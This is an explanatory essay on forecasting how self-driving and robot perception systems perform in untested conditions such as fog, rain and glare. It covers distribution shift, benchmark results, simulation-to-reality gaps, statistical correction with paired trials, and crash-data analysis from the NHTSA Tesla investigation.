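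Another popular warning sign is disagreement among an ensemble, a group of neural networks trained separately on the same data. But the networks can agree and all be wrong. Rocha and colleagues tested this on a mathematical ripple pattern. An exact formula recovered from the training data determined the answers to 56.3% of the distant queries, and ensembles were confidently wrong on those queries.

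Confidence is also unreliable in language models. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) compared versions of a model saved during training. Perplexity is low when a model gives the correct output a high probability. On familiar data, lower perplexity went with higher accuracy (a correlation of −0.94). On unfamiliar data, the most accurate version had one of the highest perplexities.

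### Why accuracy in a new place depends on assumptions

A developer often has plenty of recordings from a new city but no labels to show what the detector got right. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) proved in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* that the developer cannot work out an arbitrary detector's accuracy in the new city without assuming something about how the two cities differ. This holds even with complete knowledge of the old city and of which images occur in the new one.

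An invented example shows why. A detector judges 100 images from the old city, half of which contain a pedestrian:

| Old city | Detector reports a pedestrian | Detector reports none |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian present | 45 | 5 |
| No pedestrian | 15 | 35 |

A model reports a pedestrian in 60 of 100 images and makes 20 errors. In a new city, it reports a pedestrian in 80 of every 100 images. The increase has at least two possible explanations.

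The first possibility is that the new city has more of the kind of image that triggers a report, and each kind is as likely as before to contain a pedestrian. Statisticians call this *covariate shift*. A quarter of the reports are still wrong (15 of 60), as are an eighth of the other verdicts (5 of 40), but reports make up more of the verdicts, so the error rate rises to 22.5%.

The other explanation, called *label shift*, is that the new city has more pedestrians, but they look much the same as in the old one. The detector therefore still misses 10% of them and gives false alarms on 30% of empty images. For it to report pedestrians in 80 of every 100 images, about 83 must contain them, and the error rate falls to 13.3%.

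Both explanations fit everything the developer has observed, but the detector will get worse if one is true and better if the other is. Garg and colleagues conclude that every method of estimating accuracy relies on some assumption about the change and will fail when that assumption is false.

O'Brien and colleagues' formula for a new region assumes covariate shift. It also requires every situation in the new region to have occurred in the tests, so it cannot produce a forecast for fog 4.

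Methods based on unlabeled data can still work well when the change is mild. Garg and colleagues proposed one called Average Thresholded Confidence. If a detector was right on 80% of labeled images, they find the confidence level that 80% of those images exceed. If only 55% of images in the new city exceed it, they forecast an accuracy of 55%. In their tests, these forecasts were two to four times as accurate as those from earlier methods.

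Yu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *ODP-Bench*, compared ten methods of this kind using 1,444 trained models and 29 datasets. They called a method effective on a dataset if it ranked the models by accuracy with a rank correlation above 0.7. These are six of the datasets:

| Dataset | What changed | Effective methods, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | Artificial blur, fog and other damage | 9 |
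| NICO++ | Background | 9 |
| ImageNet-C | Artificial damage to larger photographs | 4 |
| CheXpert | Patient group | 1 |
| iWildCam | Camera location | 0 |
| TerraInc | Camera location | 0 |

Average Thresholded Confidence scored 0.951 on CIFAR-10-C but 0.370 on TerraInc and 0.052 on CheXpert. Another method became less reliable as the artificial damage got more severe. A high score shows only that a method ranked the models correctly, and its estimates of their accuracy could still be far off.

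Results from wildlife cameras at new locations suggest that it would be hard to forecast a self-driving car's performance in a new city from unlabeled video, though findings from wildlife photos may not apply to driving.

### Accuracy on the line

A developer can also forecast from other systems' results. Suppose 20 cars have driven in both clear air and fog 4. If the cars that do better in clear air also do better in fog, the developer can draw a line through the 20 results and use it to forecast how a new car that has driven only in clear air will do in fog 4.

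In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) found that image classifiers' accuracy on familiar images predicted their accuracy on unfamiliar ones surprisingly well. They trained models in many different ways and compared each one's accuracy on both, using a scale stretched near 0% and 100%. For images with artificial fog, a straight line explained 99% of the variation among 790 models. The models usually did worse on the unfamiliar images, but by a predictable amount.

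The approach requires other systems' results in the new condition, so it cannot forecast performance in a type of fog where no system has been tested. Miller and colleagues also reported exceptions. Among models that classified tissue samples from familiar hospitals with 95% accuracy, accuracy at a new hospital ranged from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95%.

Later work found exceptions within datasets that seemed to follow the line. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (2025), Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues searched for groups of unfamiliar images on which the usually better models did worse. For wildlife photographs from a new location, the correlation between accuracy on familiar and unfamiliar images was 0.89 overall but −0.77 on a group of up to 1,000 images, about 16% of the total. This group included partly hidden animals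 and infrared shots. For chest X-rays, the correlation was 0.86 overall but −0.60 on a group of 55,000 images, 77% of the total.

The researchers chose each group of images using one set of models and checked it on another, which makes it less likely that they found the odd groups simply by searching a large collection. Random groups kept the strong positive correlation. The correlation probably reverses in the chosen groups because models learn shortcuts, such as relying on daylight, that raise accuracy in familiar conditions and lower it where the shortcut fails. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2025) shows that noisy data combined with irrelevant features can also reverse the correlation.

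The original pattern may partly reflect the choice of tests. In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* (2025), Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues derived the conditions under which a test exposes reliance on shortcuts, and showed that the pattern disappears under those conditions. They still found the pattern in most of the leading datasets they checked, which suggests that those datasets don't test for reliance on shortcuts.

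Success in one new condition is weak evidence of success in another. Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025), in *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, trained language models to judge how two sentences are logically related, then tested them on seven unfamiliar datasets. One model scored 96.1% on familiar data, 86.0% on one unfamiliar dataset and 49.7% on another, where guessing would give 50%. After allowing for performance on familiar data, they found no consistent pattern to which of the unfamiliar datasets had scores that rose and fell together. These were older models doing a single task, but the results give developers reason to be careful about, for example, treating a self-driving car's success in snow as evidence that it will handle a dust storm.

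### Changing one thing on a familiar road

*Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026) measures how much worse driving models perform in unfamiliar conditions, using 100 pairs of short routes built in the CARLA simulator. Both routes in a pair have the same location, road and traffic, but one uses a standard CARLA situation and the other changes one thing about it, such as replacing a pedestrian with an animal. There are 17 types of changed scenario, and the rules forbid training on any of them.

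The success rates of seven trained models fell by an average of 22.8%. This is a relative figure. In absolute terms, the average fell from 63.0% to 48.0%, or 15 percentage points. These are the four strongest models, along with a scripted expert that receives exact information from the simulator:

| Model | Standard routes | Changed routes |
|---|---|---|
| PlanT 2.0 | 85.0% | 58.0% |
| SimLingo | 79.3% | 55.0% |
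| TF++ | 78.5% | 61.1% |
| HiP-AD | 70.7% | 56.7% |
| Scripted expert | 97.0% | 95.3% |

The expert's results show that nearly all the changed routes were drivable. The four strongest models stayed ahead of the other three, but SimLingo fell from second place to fourth and TF++ rose from third to first.

A developer can't assume a 22.8% drop in all new conditions, because the size of the drop depended heavily on what changed. Gerstenecker and colleagues combined success rate with a driving score that penalizes infractions. For the four strongest models, the combined score fell by an average of 53.6% when the car had to do something it had rarely been shown, such as stopping at a fully blocked road. It fell by 33.6% when the car had to steer around unfamiliar obstacles, but by only 7.2% when it had to slow down for something unfamiliar. The models did better still when the change, such as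 roadworks in another lane, didn't affect the car's path.

Every model's combined score fell from about 100 to 0 when a wall blocked the road. In most cases, the wall was printed with a picture of a road. TF++ hit the wall even though it uses lidar, a laser sensor that measures distance. PlanT 2.0 scored 100 at standard roadworks but 0 when the researchers removed the traffic cones and left the large warning sign, even though the simulator gave the model the exact position of every object.

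These figures come from seven models tested on one set of changes. Researchers have since begun testing newer systems on the same routes, for example in *AutoAgent0* (2026).

### Factors nobody recorded

The traffic cones are an example of an unrecorded factor. A developer who tracked roadworks but not cones would have given PlanT 2.0 a perfect record at roadworks, and the resulting forecast would have been right at every site with cones but at no others.

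A forecast that ignores a factor can be right on average as long as that factor stays as common as it was in the tests. Car B fails only when the sun is low. In a winter when the sun is low on 60% of journeys instead of 37.5%, its success rate would fall from 62.5% to 40% in every cell, even if the fog and the bends stayed the same. O'Brien and colleagues' errors of around 10 points on images from other cameras may have a similar cause.

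Developers can check for a missing factor by comparing the same cell across places or seasons. Suppose a car succeeds on 90% of 200 journeys in fog 2 on bend 1 in June, and on 70% of 200 in December. The 20-point difference is about five times its standard error of 3.9 points, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance, and something other than fog and bends almost certainly changed. The comparison doesn't identify that factor, and it can't detect one that was the same in both periods.

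### Software updates

After a car is updated, every condition it meets may be inside the tested range, but the new version has no test results there. Using the old grid assumes that the update made no difference, or only a known one. When Li and colleagues applied their surfaces for one vehicle detector to another, the surfaces were wrong about a third of the time, although an update will often be a smaller change than a switch of detectors.

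Small changes can still matter. Bulat and colleagues also tested a simulated warehouse robot that had to pass through gaps or stop at blocked ones. The released version stopped at blocked gaps in only one of three sets of scenes. Two versions with further training passed more gaps cleanly but never stopped at a blocked one. A developer who tested only passable gaps would have seen a clear improvement and missed the failure to stop.

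Of the three versions of the driving model PlanT 2.0, one stopped in 3 of 12 runs at gaps too narrow to drive through safely, and the other two never stopped. To check an update, a developer should run the old and new versions in the same conditions, including some where the right decision is to stop.

### Assumptions that allow a limited forecast

The simplest useful assumption is *monotonicity*, meaning that more fog never improves performance. Car A fails at fog 3 on bends 1, 2 and 3, so under this assumption it must also fail on them at fog 4, which settles three of the four new cells. The fourth, the straight road, remains undecided because under monotonicity we can extend only failures, not successes, into harder conditions. The assumption can also be false, as it was for the steering network that did worst in partial low sun.

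*Engression* (2023) presents a method that can extrapolate further if the function is strictly monotone, meaning it always rises or always falls. The method uses random variation in the conditions themselves. If fog recorded as grade 3 is sometimes slightly denser, journeys through the denser fog provide evidence about fog beyond grade 3. More of this variation makes extrapolation easier.

Pfister and Bühlmann (2024), in *Extrapolation-Aware Nonparametric Statistical Inference*, assume that performance changes no faster or slower outside the tested range than it did inside. The forecast is then an upper and a lower limit, which move further apart with distance from the tests. This conveys the uncertainty better than a single figure, but the assumption rules out a sudden collapse just past the last test.

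Known physics can also support forecasts outside the tested range. In a simple model of fog, the share of light that reaches the camera from an object is *e*^(−density × distance). If 5% gets through from 50 meters, then in fog twice as dense, 5% gets through from 25 meters. A car slow enough to need only 25 meters of warning would face a light level that its developers have already tested. However, a law supports extrapolation only for the quantity it describes. Rocha and colleagues point out that a forecast has the limitations of every fitted part used to compute it. The fog law gives the light reaching the camera, but developers still have to test how the detector responds to a closer, larger-looking object in dense fog.

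The most ambitious forecasts rest on a causal account of why the system fails. If engineers establish that Car A follows the markings in front of its bumper on straight roads, they have a reason to forecast success at fog 4, and failure once fog hides those markings. *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (2025) offers some support for this approach. It compared methods for forecasting whether language models would answer correctly after changes such as added typos or a switch of language. A method based on how the model computes its answers internally gave the best forecasts in 8 of 10 tests.

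A causal explanation needs its own tests, because a wrong one can still produce good forecasts in familiar conditions, as with agent 23's supposed trouble with platforms. To test their explanation for Car A, engineers could cover the markings on a straight road in light fog. If the car drives as before, the explanation is wrong.

### Holding out whole ranges

Developers can check an extrapolation method by hiding part of the range they have already tested. For example, they can remove every result at fog grade 3, fit the model to grades 0, 1 and 2, and forecast the removed results. Hiding a few results at random would usually be a much easier test, because the model would still have other results at the same fog grades.

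A decision tree fitted to the first three rows of Car A's grid forecasts the same results at fog 3 as at fog 2. It gets one of the four cells wrong, and in the dangerous direction, because it forecasts success on bend 1, where the car fails. The rule that adds the grades gets all four right, and so does the version with an exception for straight roads. This test can therefore expose a poor method, but it can't show what happens at fog 4.

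Suppose testers of Levy Birkental and colleagues' drone detectors had scores only at fog coefficients of 0, 0.05 and 0.07. To forecast the score at 0.10 using a rough version of Pfister and Bühlmann's assumption, they would extend both the slowest and the fastest declines between those tests.

| Detector trained on | Forecast range at 0.10 | Measured score |
|---|---|---|
| Clear images | 0 to 0.07 | 0.066 |
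| Clear and foggy images | 0.41 to 0.45 | 0.365 |

The forecast was right for the weaker detector and too optimistic for the better one. The better detector's performance had barely begun to decline by 0.07, so its results gave little information about how fast it would decline later. This problem is likely to be common with good systems, which have few failures in the tested range to learn from.

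For several of their datasets, Yu and colleagues train on all but one domain or group and test on the one left out. For cars, too, it makes sense to hold out more than fog levels, such as a whole city, a season or a software version. Boglioni and colleagues found that results in one new condition revealed little about results in another, so a developer should try several of these. Errors will usually be larger than in a random test. Even the demand scales for language models, which performed comparatively well, had more than three times the calibration error on benchmarks left out of training.

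The hidden range should be as wide as the range the developer wants to forecast. Accurate forecasts one fog grade past the data give some reason to trust a forecast for fog 4, but much less reason to trust one for fog 6, which is three grades past the last test.

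## Whether simulated and edited conditions stand for real ones

If developers hold back the results for the denser part of a simulated fog range and forecast them correctly, they have shown that the forecast works for denser simulated fog, but it may not work for real fog. Most of the driving evidence so far has this limitation, because testers can vary fog and bends independently only in a simulator or in edited images. On a real road, they can't set the fog to a chosen density on one hairpin and then repeat the drive in clear air with the same traffic.

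Real test drives rarely separate the factors that could affect performance. In *Multimodal End-to-End Learning for Autonomous Steering in Adverse Road and Weather Conditions*, Maanpää, Taher and colleagues (2020) recorded 28 hours of driving in Finland to train networks that steer a car. They kept four drives for testing: 15 minutes on wet asphalt, 4 on gravel in the fall, 6 on asphalt under snow and slush, and 5 on snow-covered gravel. Each combination of road surface and snow cover was tested on only one drive, so if a network steered badly on the snowy gravel, the cause could be the snow, the gravel or the bends on that road.

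Engineers call the difference between a simulated condition and its real counterpart the *reality gap*. According to the survey *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (2026), it can affect both whether a system passes individual tests and whether the testing is judged adequate.

### How software adds fog to a photograph

The standard formula, known as the Koschmieder model, combines the exponential law from the previous section with a pale glow that the fog adds:

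share of light that gets through = *e*^(−density × distance)

brightness in the image = share × object's brightness + (1 − share) × fog's brightness

At full strength, the fog that Li and colleagues added to street photographs has a density of 0.06 per meter, so the share of light that gets through from 50 meters away is *e*^(−3), the 5% mentioned earlier. If a car at that distance is 0.3 darker than the road behind it in clear air (on a brightness scale from 0 to 1), the fog reduces the difference to 0.015. At 10 meters, 55% of the light gets through and the difference is still 0.16.

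Meteorologists commonly define visibility as the distance at which 5% of the light gets through, so this is fog with a visibility of 50 meters. At half strength the visibility is 100 meters, and at quarter strength it is 200 meters, the limit in the invented domain for the mountain region. The formula therefore connects an edited photograph to visibility, which an instrument can measure on a real road.

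To add fog to a photograph, the software needs the distance to everything in the picture, which Li and colleagues estimated from the photograph itself. If the estimate for an object is wrong, the software gives it the wrong amount of fog. The basic version also assumes that the fog is equally dense everywhere. It changes only the picture, so it leaves out other effects of the weather, such as drops of water on the lens.

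### A formula that matched the images but not the steering

Ghalan and colleagues tried this formula in their steering study and abandoned it. On the road area of the image, it accounted for about 85% of the variation in the simulator's own fog (R² = 0.848). Yet the steering network reacted far more strongly to the formula's fog than to the simulator's. Formulas for night failed in the same way.

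They don't give a cause. One plausible explanation is that R² counts every pixel in the road area, and lane markings cover only a few of them. A formula that fits the asphalt well could get a high score even if it makes the markings, the part of the image the network depends on most, too faint to use.

Similar-looking images can therefore produce different behavior, so testers have to compare the system's responses as well as the images. Here, a developer who relied on the formula would have underestimated how well the network handled the simulator's fog. With another network, the formula could lead to an overestimate. The result also doesn't show which fog was more realistic, because both were artificial.

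The researchers also considered ACDC, a collection that pairs real photographs taken in bad weather with clear views of the same places. They rejected it because the two photographs in each pair were taken on separate drives, so the viewpoint and the scene differ as well as the weather.

### Forecasting a robot's success from edited photographs

The most direct check is to forecast performance from artificial conditions and then run the system in real ones. Majumdar, Sharma and colleagues (2025) did this in *Predictive Red Teaming* with a robot arm that picks up objects from a table. They tested two control programs that each succeeded about 65% of the time in normal conditions, and changed twelve things, including the color of the lighting and the color and height of the table.

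For each change, an image-editing model altered photographs from the start of normal trials, for example by turning the light blue. It made four attempts at each photograph, and a second model picked the best one or rejected them all. The researchers then measured how far each of 100 edited images was from normal ones in the control program's internal representation. They counted an image as unusual if its distance exceeded a cut-off, which they set so that about 35% of normal images were unusual, to match the failure rate in normal trials. The forecast success rate was the share of edited images that were not unusual. If 80 of the 100 blue-lit images were unusual, the forecast would be 20%.

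They compared these forecasts with more than 500 trials on the real robot, at least 20 for each program in each condition.

| | First program | Second program |
|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation between forecast and real success | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Average error with edited images | 10 points | 19 points |
| Average error with real photographs of the changed conditions | 20 points | 21 points |

The method correctly predicted that raising or lowering the table would hurt performance much more than a person standing close to it. The real success rate fell to about 10% when the table height changed and barely changed when the person was there.

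The first program's average error of 10 points is about as low as this experiment could have measured, because with only 20 trials, a measured success rate is typically off by up to 9 points by chance. The second program's error of 19 points is about twice what chance would produce, so some of it is probably real forecasting error, although Majumdar and colleagues describe it as roughly in the range of noise too.

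More surprisingly, the last row of the table shows that real photographs of the changed conditions gave no better forecasts than edited ones. This suggests that the main source of error was not unrealistic editing, but it may have been treating unusual images as failures. However, there were only about 20 real photographs per condition, so those forecasts were noisier.

Some of the edits were visibly wrong. Changing the color of the light left the shadows as they were, and a new object could have a different shape in each of the robot's two cameras. The method also cannot account for a change that doesn't show in the image, such as a heavier object. This limit matters in driving, where editing a photograph to show an icy road does not make the car slide.

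### Artificial snow, fog and darkness against the real thing

In *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025) tested roughly 25 models that label every pixel of a driving scene as road, car, person and so on. All the models were trained on ordinary street photographs. The researchers scored them on images with 15 kinds of artificial damage at medium strength and on images of actual bad weather and darkness from the ACDC dataset, then correlated the two sets of scores.

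| Real condition | Artificial condition | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| All | Average of all 15 | 0.759 |
| Snow | Snow | 0.867 |
| Fog | Frost | 0.680 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.349 |
| Night | Changed brightness | 0.270 |

The artificial snow gave the best match even though it looked unlike real snow to a human observer. The steering result was the reverse, with similar images leading to different behavior. *A Data Efficiency Study of Synthetic Fog for Object Detection* (2026) reports that no measure of how realistic artificial fog is has been widely accepted. People in that study said which of two kinds of fog they preferred, but the snow result suggests that human preference may be a poor guide to how a model will respond.

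Agnihotri and colleagues conclude from the overall correlation of 0.759 that researchers need not photograph real bad weather. That conclusion is too strong for fog, where the correlation was 0.349. With about 25 models, a correlation that low is compatible with almost no relationship. Oddly, artificial frost predicted performance in real fog better than artificial fog did. Perhaps good models tend to do better on most kinds of damaged image, in which case the overall correlation is little evidence that any particular effect is realistic.

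The fog in this study came from edits that ignore distance, not from the Koschmieder formula, so its poor results are only indirect evidence about that formula. Even with a correlation of 0.867, every model could score 20 points lower in real snow than in artificial snow. Such a gap would put Li and colleagues' boundaries in the wrong place, and they have not tested those boundaries in natural weather.

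Testing whether simulated fog stands for real fog would take labeled photographs of real fog, which are scarce. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that the Foggy Driving test set has 101 images. If each image contained one vehicle and a detector found 80% of the vehicles, that rate would be uncertain by about 8 percentage points either way. Dividing the images by fog density would make the rate for each group more uncertain.

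How much the gap between simulation and reality matters depends on the purpose of the test. Practitioners interviewed for *In the Driver's Seat* (2026), a study of several companies, said that a simulator could be adequate for testing planning or control but unsuitable for testing perception. By that reasoning, simulated bends are probably more trustworthy than simulated fog, at least on dry roads. *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Lambertenghi, 2025) compared a small physical vehicle with its digital copy on indoor courses, without weather, and found conditions in which failures in one kind of test did not carry over to another.

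### When 50 millimeters of rain is really 31

An artificial condition can be realistic in kind and still have the wrong strength. Some test tracks spray real water on real cars, which avoids the problems of edited images. However, Xia, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *From Nominal Intensity to Equivalent Rainfall*, cite measurements at two European facilities showing that the rain was often lighter than the setting:

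| Facility | Setting (mm per hour) | Measured (mm per hour) |
|---|---|---|
| CARISSMA | 10 | 8.7 |
| CARISSMA | 25 | 17.4 |
| CARISSMA | 50 | 31.2 |
| PAVIN | 17 | 19 |
| PAVIN | 50 | 39 |
| PAVIN | 101 | 83 |

A developer who recorded a pass at 50 millimeters of rain per hour at CARISSMA would have tested the car in about 31. If the written domain then allowed 50, it would include rain heavier than the car was tested in.

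The size of the drops matters too. In one experiment that Xia and colleagues describe, a laser sensor received fewer reflections from a target as the rain got heavier, but the number partly recovered at 120 millimeters per hour. The experimenters attributed the recovery to a change of nozzles, which altered the size and spread of the drops. Someone who saw only the rainfall settings might instead conclude that the sensor works better in extreme rain.

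Xia and colleagues propose measuring artificial rain along the sensor's line of sight. They recorded the size and speed of drops at 45 points in an area of 2.4 by 7.2 meters and compared the results with about 10,000 measurements of natural rain. They also checked the laser sensor's readings against 728 samples from real rain. Even at a single setting, the spray was uneven. Along the two paths they recommend, it was equivalent to natural rain of 11.5 and 8.3 millimeters per hour.

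Image edits often have no physical scale. Lambertenghi, Leonhard and Stocco (2025), in *Benchmarking Image Perturbations for Testing Automated Driving Assistance Systems*, increased each effect until they could no longer understand the scene, then divided the range below that point into five levels. This is a reasonable way to look for weaknesses, but a pass at level 3 cannot be converted into a visibility limit in meters. *FogDrive* (2026), a simulated driving dataset, uses three calibrated fog densities but still advises checking any result against real measurements before applying it to real fog.

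### Correcting many simulations with a few real trials

Even an inaccurate simulator can be useful if testers know how inaccurate it is. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, run some trials twice, once on a real robot and once in a simulated copy of the same scene. They use the average difference to correct a much larger number of simulations:

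corrected success rate = average of the extra simulations + average of (real result − simulated result) in the paired trials

Suppose a car succeeds in 85% of 1,000 simulated drives on foggy bends. The testers also run 50 paired trials, in which it succeeds 42 times in simulation and 37 times on a real track. The success rate in these trials is 10 percentage points lower on the track, so subtracting 10 points from 85% gives a corrected success rate of 75%.

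The correction removes the simulator's average error whether or not the simulator gets individual trials right. The precision of the answer does depend on that. Here are two invented simulators with the same average error:

| Outcome of 50 paired trials | First simulator | Second simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Success in both | 37 | 32 |
| Success only in simulation | 5 | 10 |
| Success only in reality | 0 | 5 |
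| Failure in both | 8 | 3 |
| Corrected success rate | 75% | 75% |
| Standard error | 4.4 points | 7.7 points |

The 50 real trials alone would give a success rate of 74% with a standard error of 6.2 points. Adding the first simulator's results improves the estimate about as much as doubling the number of real trials would. Adding the second's makes the estimate worse, because its successes and failures often occur in different trials from the real ones. A developer who compared only the averages would think the two simulators were equally good.

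In experiments with robot arms, Badithela and colleagues used simulation to reach similar precision with 20–25% fewer real trials. The saving is modest, but real trials are more expensive than simulated ones. The team also reports a case in which simulation differed too much from reality to help.

The method requires testers to choose the real trials at random from the conditions they want to forecast. Fifty paired trials in clear air would not correct a simulator's results in fog, and a correction averaged over all conditions could be wrong in each of them. To correct the figure for every cell of a grid, a developer needs paired trials in each one. For fog, that means waiting for foggy weather or using a fog chamber, measuring the visibility, and rebuilding the scene in the simulator.

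It is also of little use for very rare failures. Even if all 50 pairs agreed, the simulator and the real track could still disagree in up to 6% of trials under the 3/*n* rule. An operator who can accept only one crash in 10,000 journeys would learn almost nothing from that bound.

### Crashes in glare, fog and dust

Crash records have no reality gap, but they have other problems, as NHTSA's investigation of Tesla's Full Self-Driving shows. The investigation began in October 2024 with four crash reports. When NHTSA upgraded it in March 2026, it covered nine crashes and an estimated 3.2 million vehicles.

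The count of nine crashes is probably incomplete. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labeling had prevented it from identifying crashes uniformly, and the agency believes this could have led to under-reporting. Six more recent incidents are under review. Tesla has also updated the software that detects when the cameras' view has deteriorated. According to Tesla's own analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if it had been installed at the time.

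On July 2, 2026, NHTSA sent Tesla 24 requests in *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), with answers due by August 12. The letter appears to be the latest official document in the case, and there seems to have been no recall so far. In one request, NHTSA asked for something close to a row of a performance grid: the maximum distance at which the system detects and classifies objects in clear conditions, fog, smoke and glare, with the visibility range or fog density for each figure. In another, it asked which poor-visibility conditions the system cannot recognize.

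Another question in the letter is whether several public statements are accurate, including Elon Musk's "Tesla FSD can operate in all conditions". Musk's statement amounts to a claim about the system's operational design domain, and a developer would need evidence from every condition to support it.

### The mileage behind a failure rate

Calculating a crash rate for poor visibility also requires knowing how many miles the cars drove in it with the system on. NHTSA has asked Tesla for monthly mileage by driving mode and vehicle model, but not by visibility. Nine crashes would be 0.9 per million miles if the cars drove 10 million miles in poor visibility, and 0.018 if they drove 500 million. The public documents don't show which mileage is closer to the true figure, or whether either rate is higher than in clear air.

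Published comparisons by weather have the same problem. The case-control study found lower accident odds for automated vehicles in rain, but this could be partly because operators kept those vehicles off wet roads. Anyone using Waymo's crash counts by city to forecast performance in fog would first need to split both crashes and miles by weather.

A usable record would give the following for every stretch of driving, including the uneventful ones:

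- whether the system was on, and which software version it was running
- visibility in meters, rainfall, and the sun's position relative to the car
- the type of road and the radius of its bends
- any crash, any warning, and any moment when the driver took over

Takeovers matter because the system has still failed when a driver brakes in time to prevent a crash. Drivers may also switch the system off in thick fog, so a developer cannot use how often fog occurs to estimate how many miles the system drives in it.

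The visibility figures should come from a source other than the software under investigation, such as weather stations. If the software doesn't detect that glare has impaired the cameras, the car's log will record those miles as clear. Crashes on those miles would then count as crashes in good visibility, and the crash rate for glare would look lower than it is. The sun's position relative to the car is easier to establish, since it can be calculated from the time, the place and the car's direction.

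Even with perfect mileage data, the crash rate would be uncertain, because nine observed crashes are compatible with an expected number from about 4 to 17. Dividing them among fog, glare and dust would leave only a few in each group. Warnings and takeovers are presumably much more common, so their rates in each condition could be estimated much sooner.
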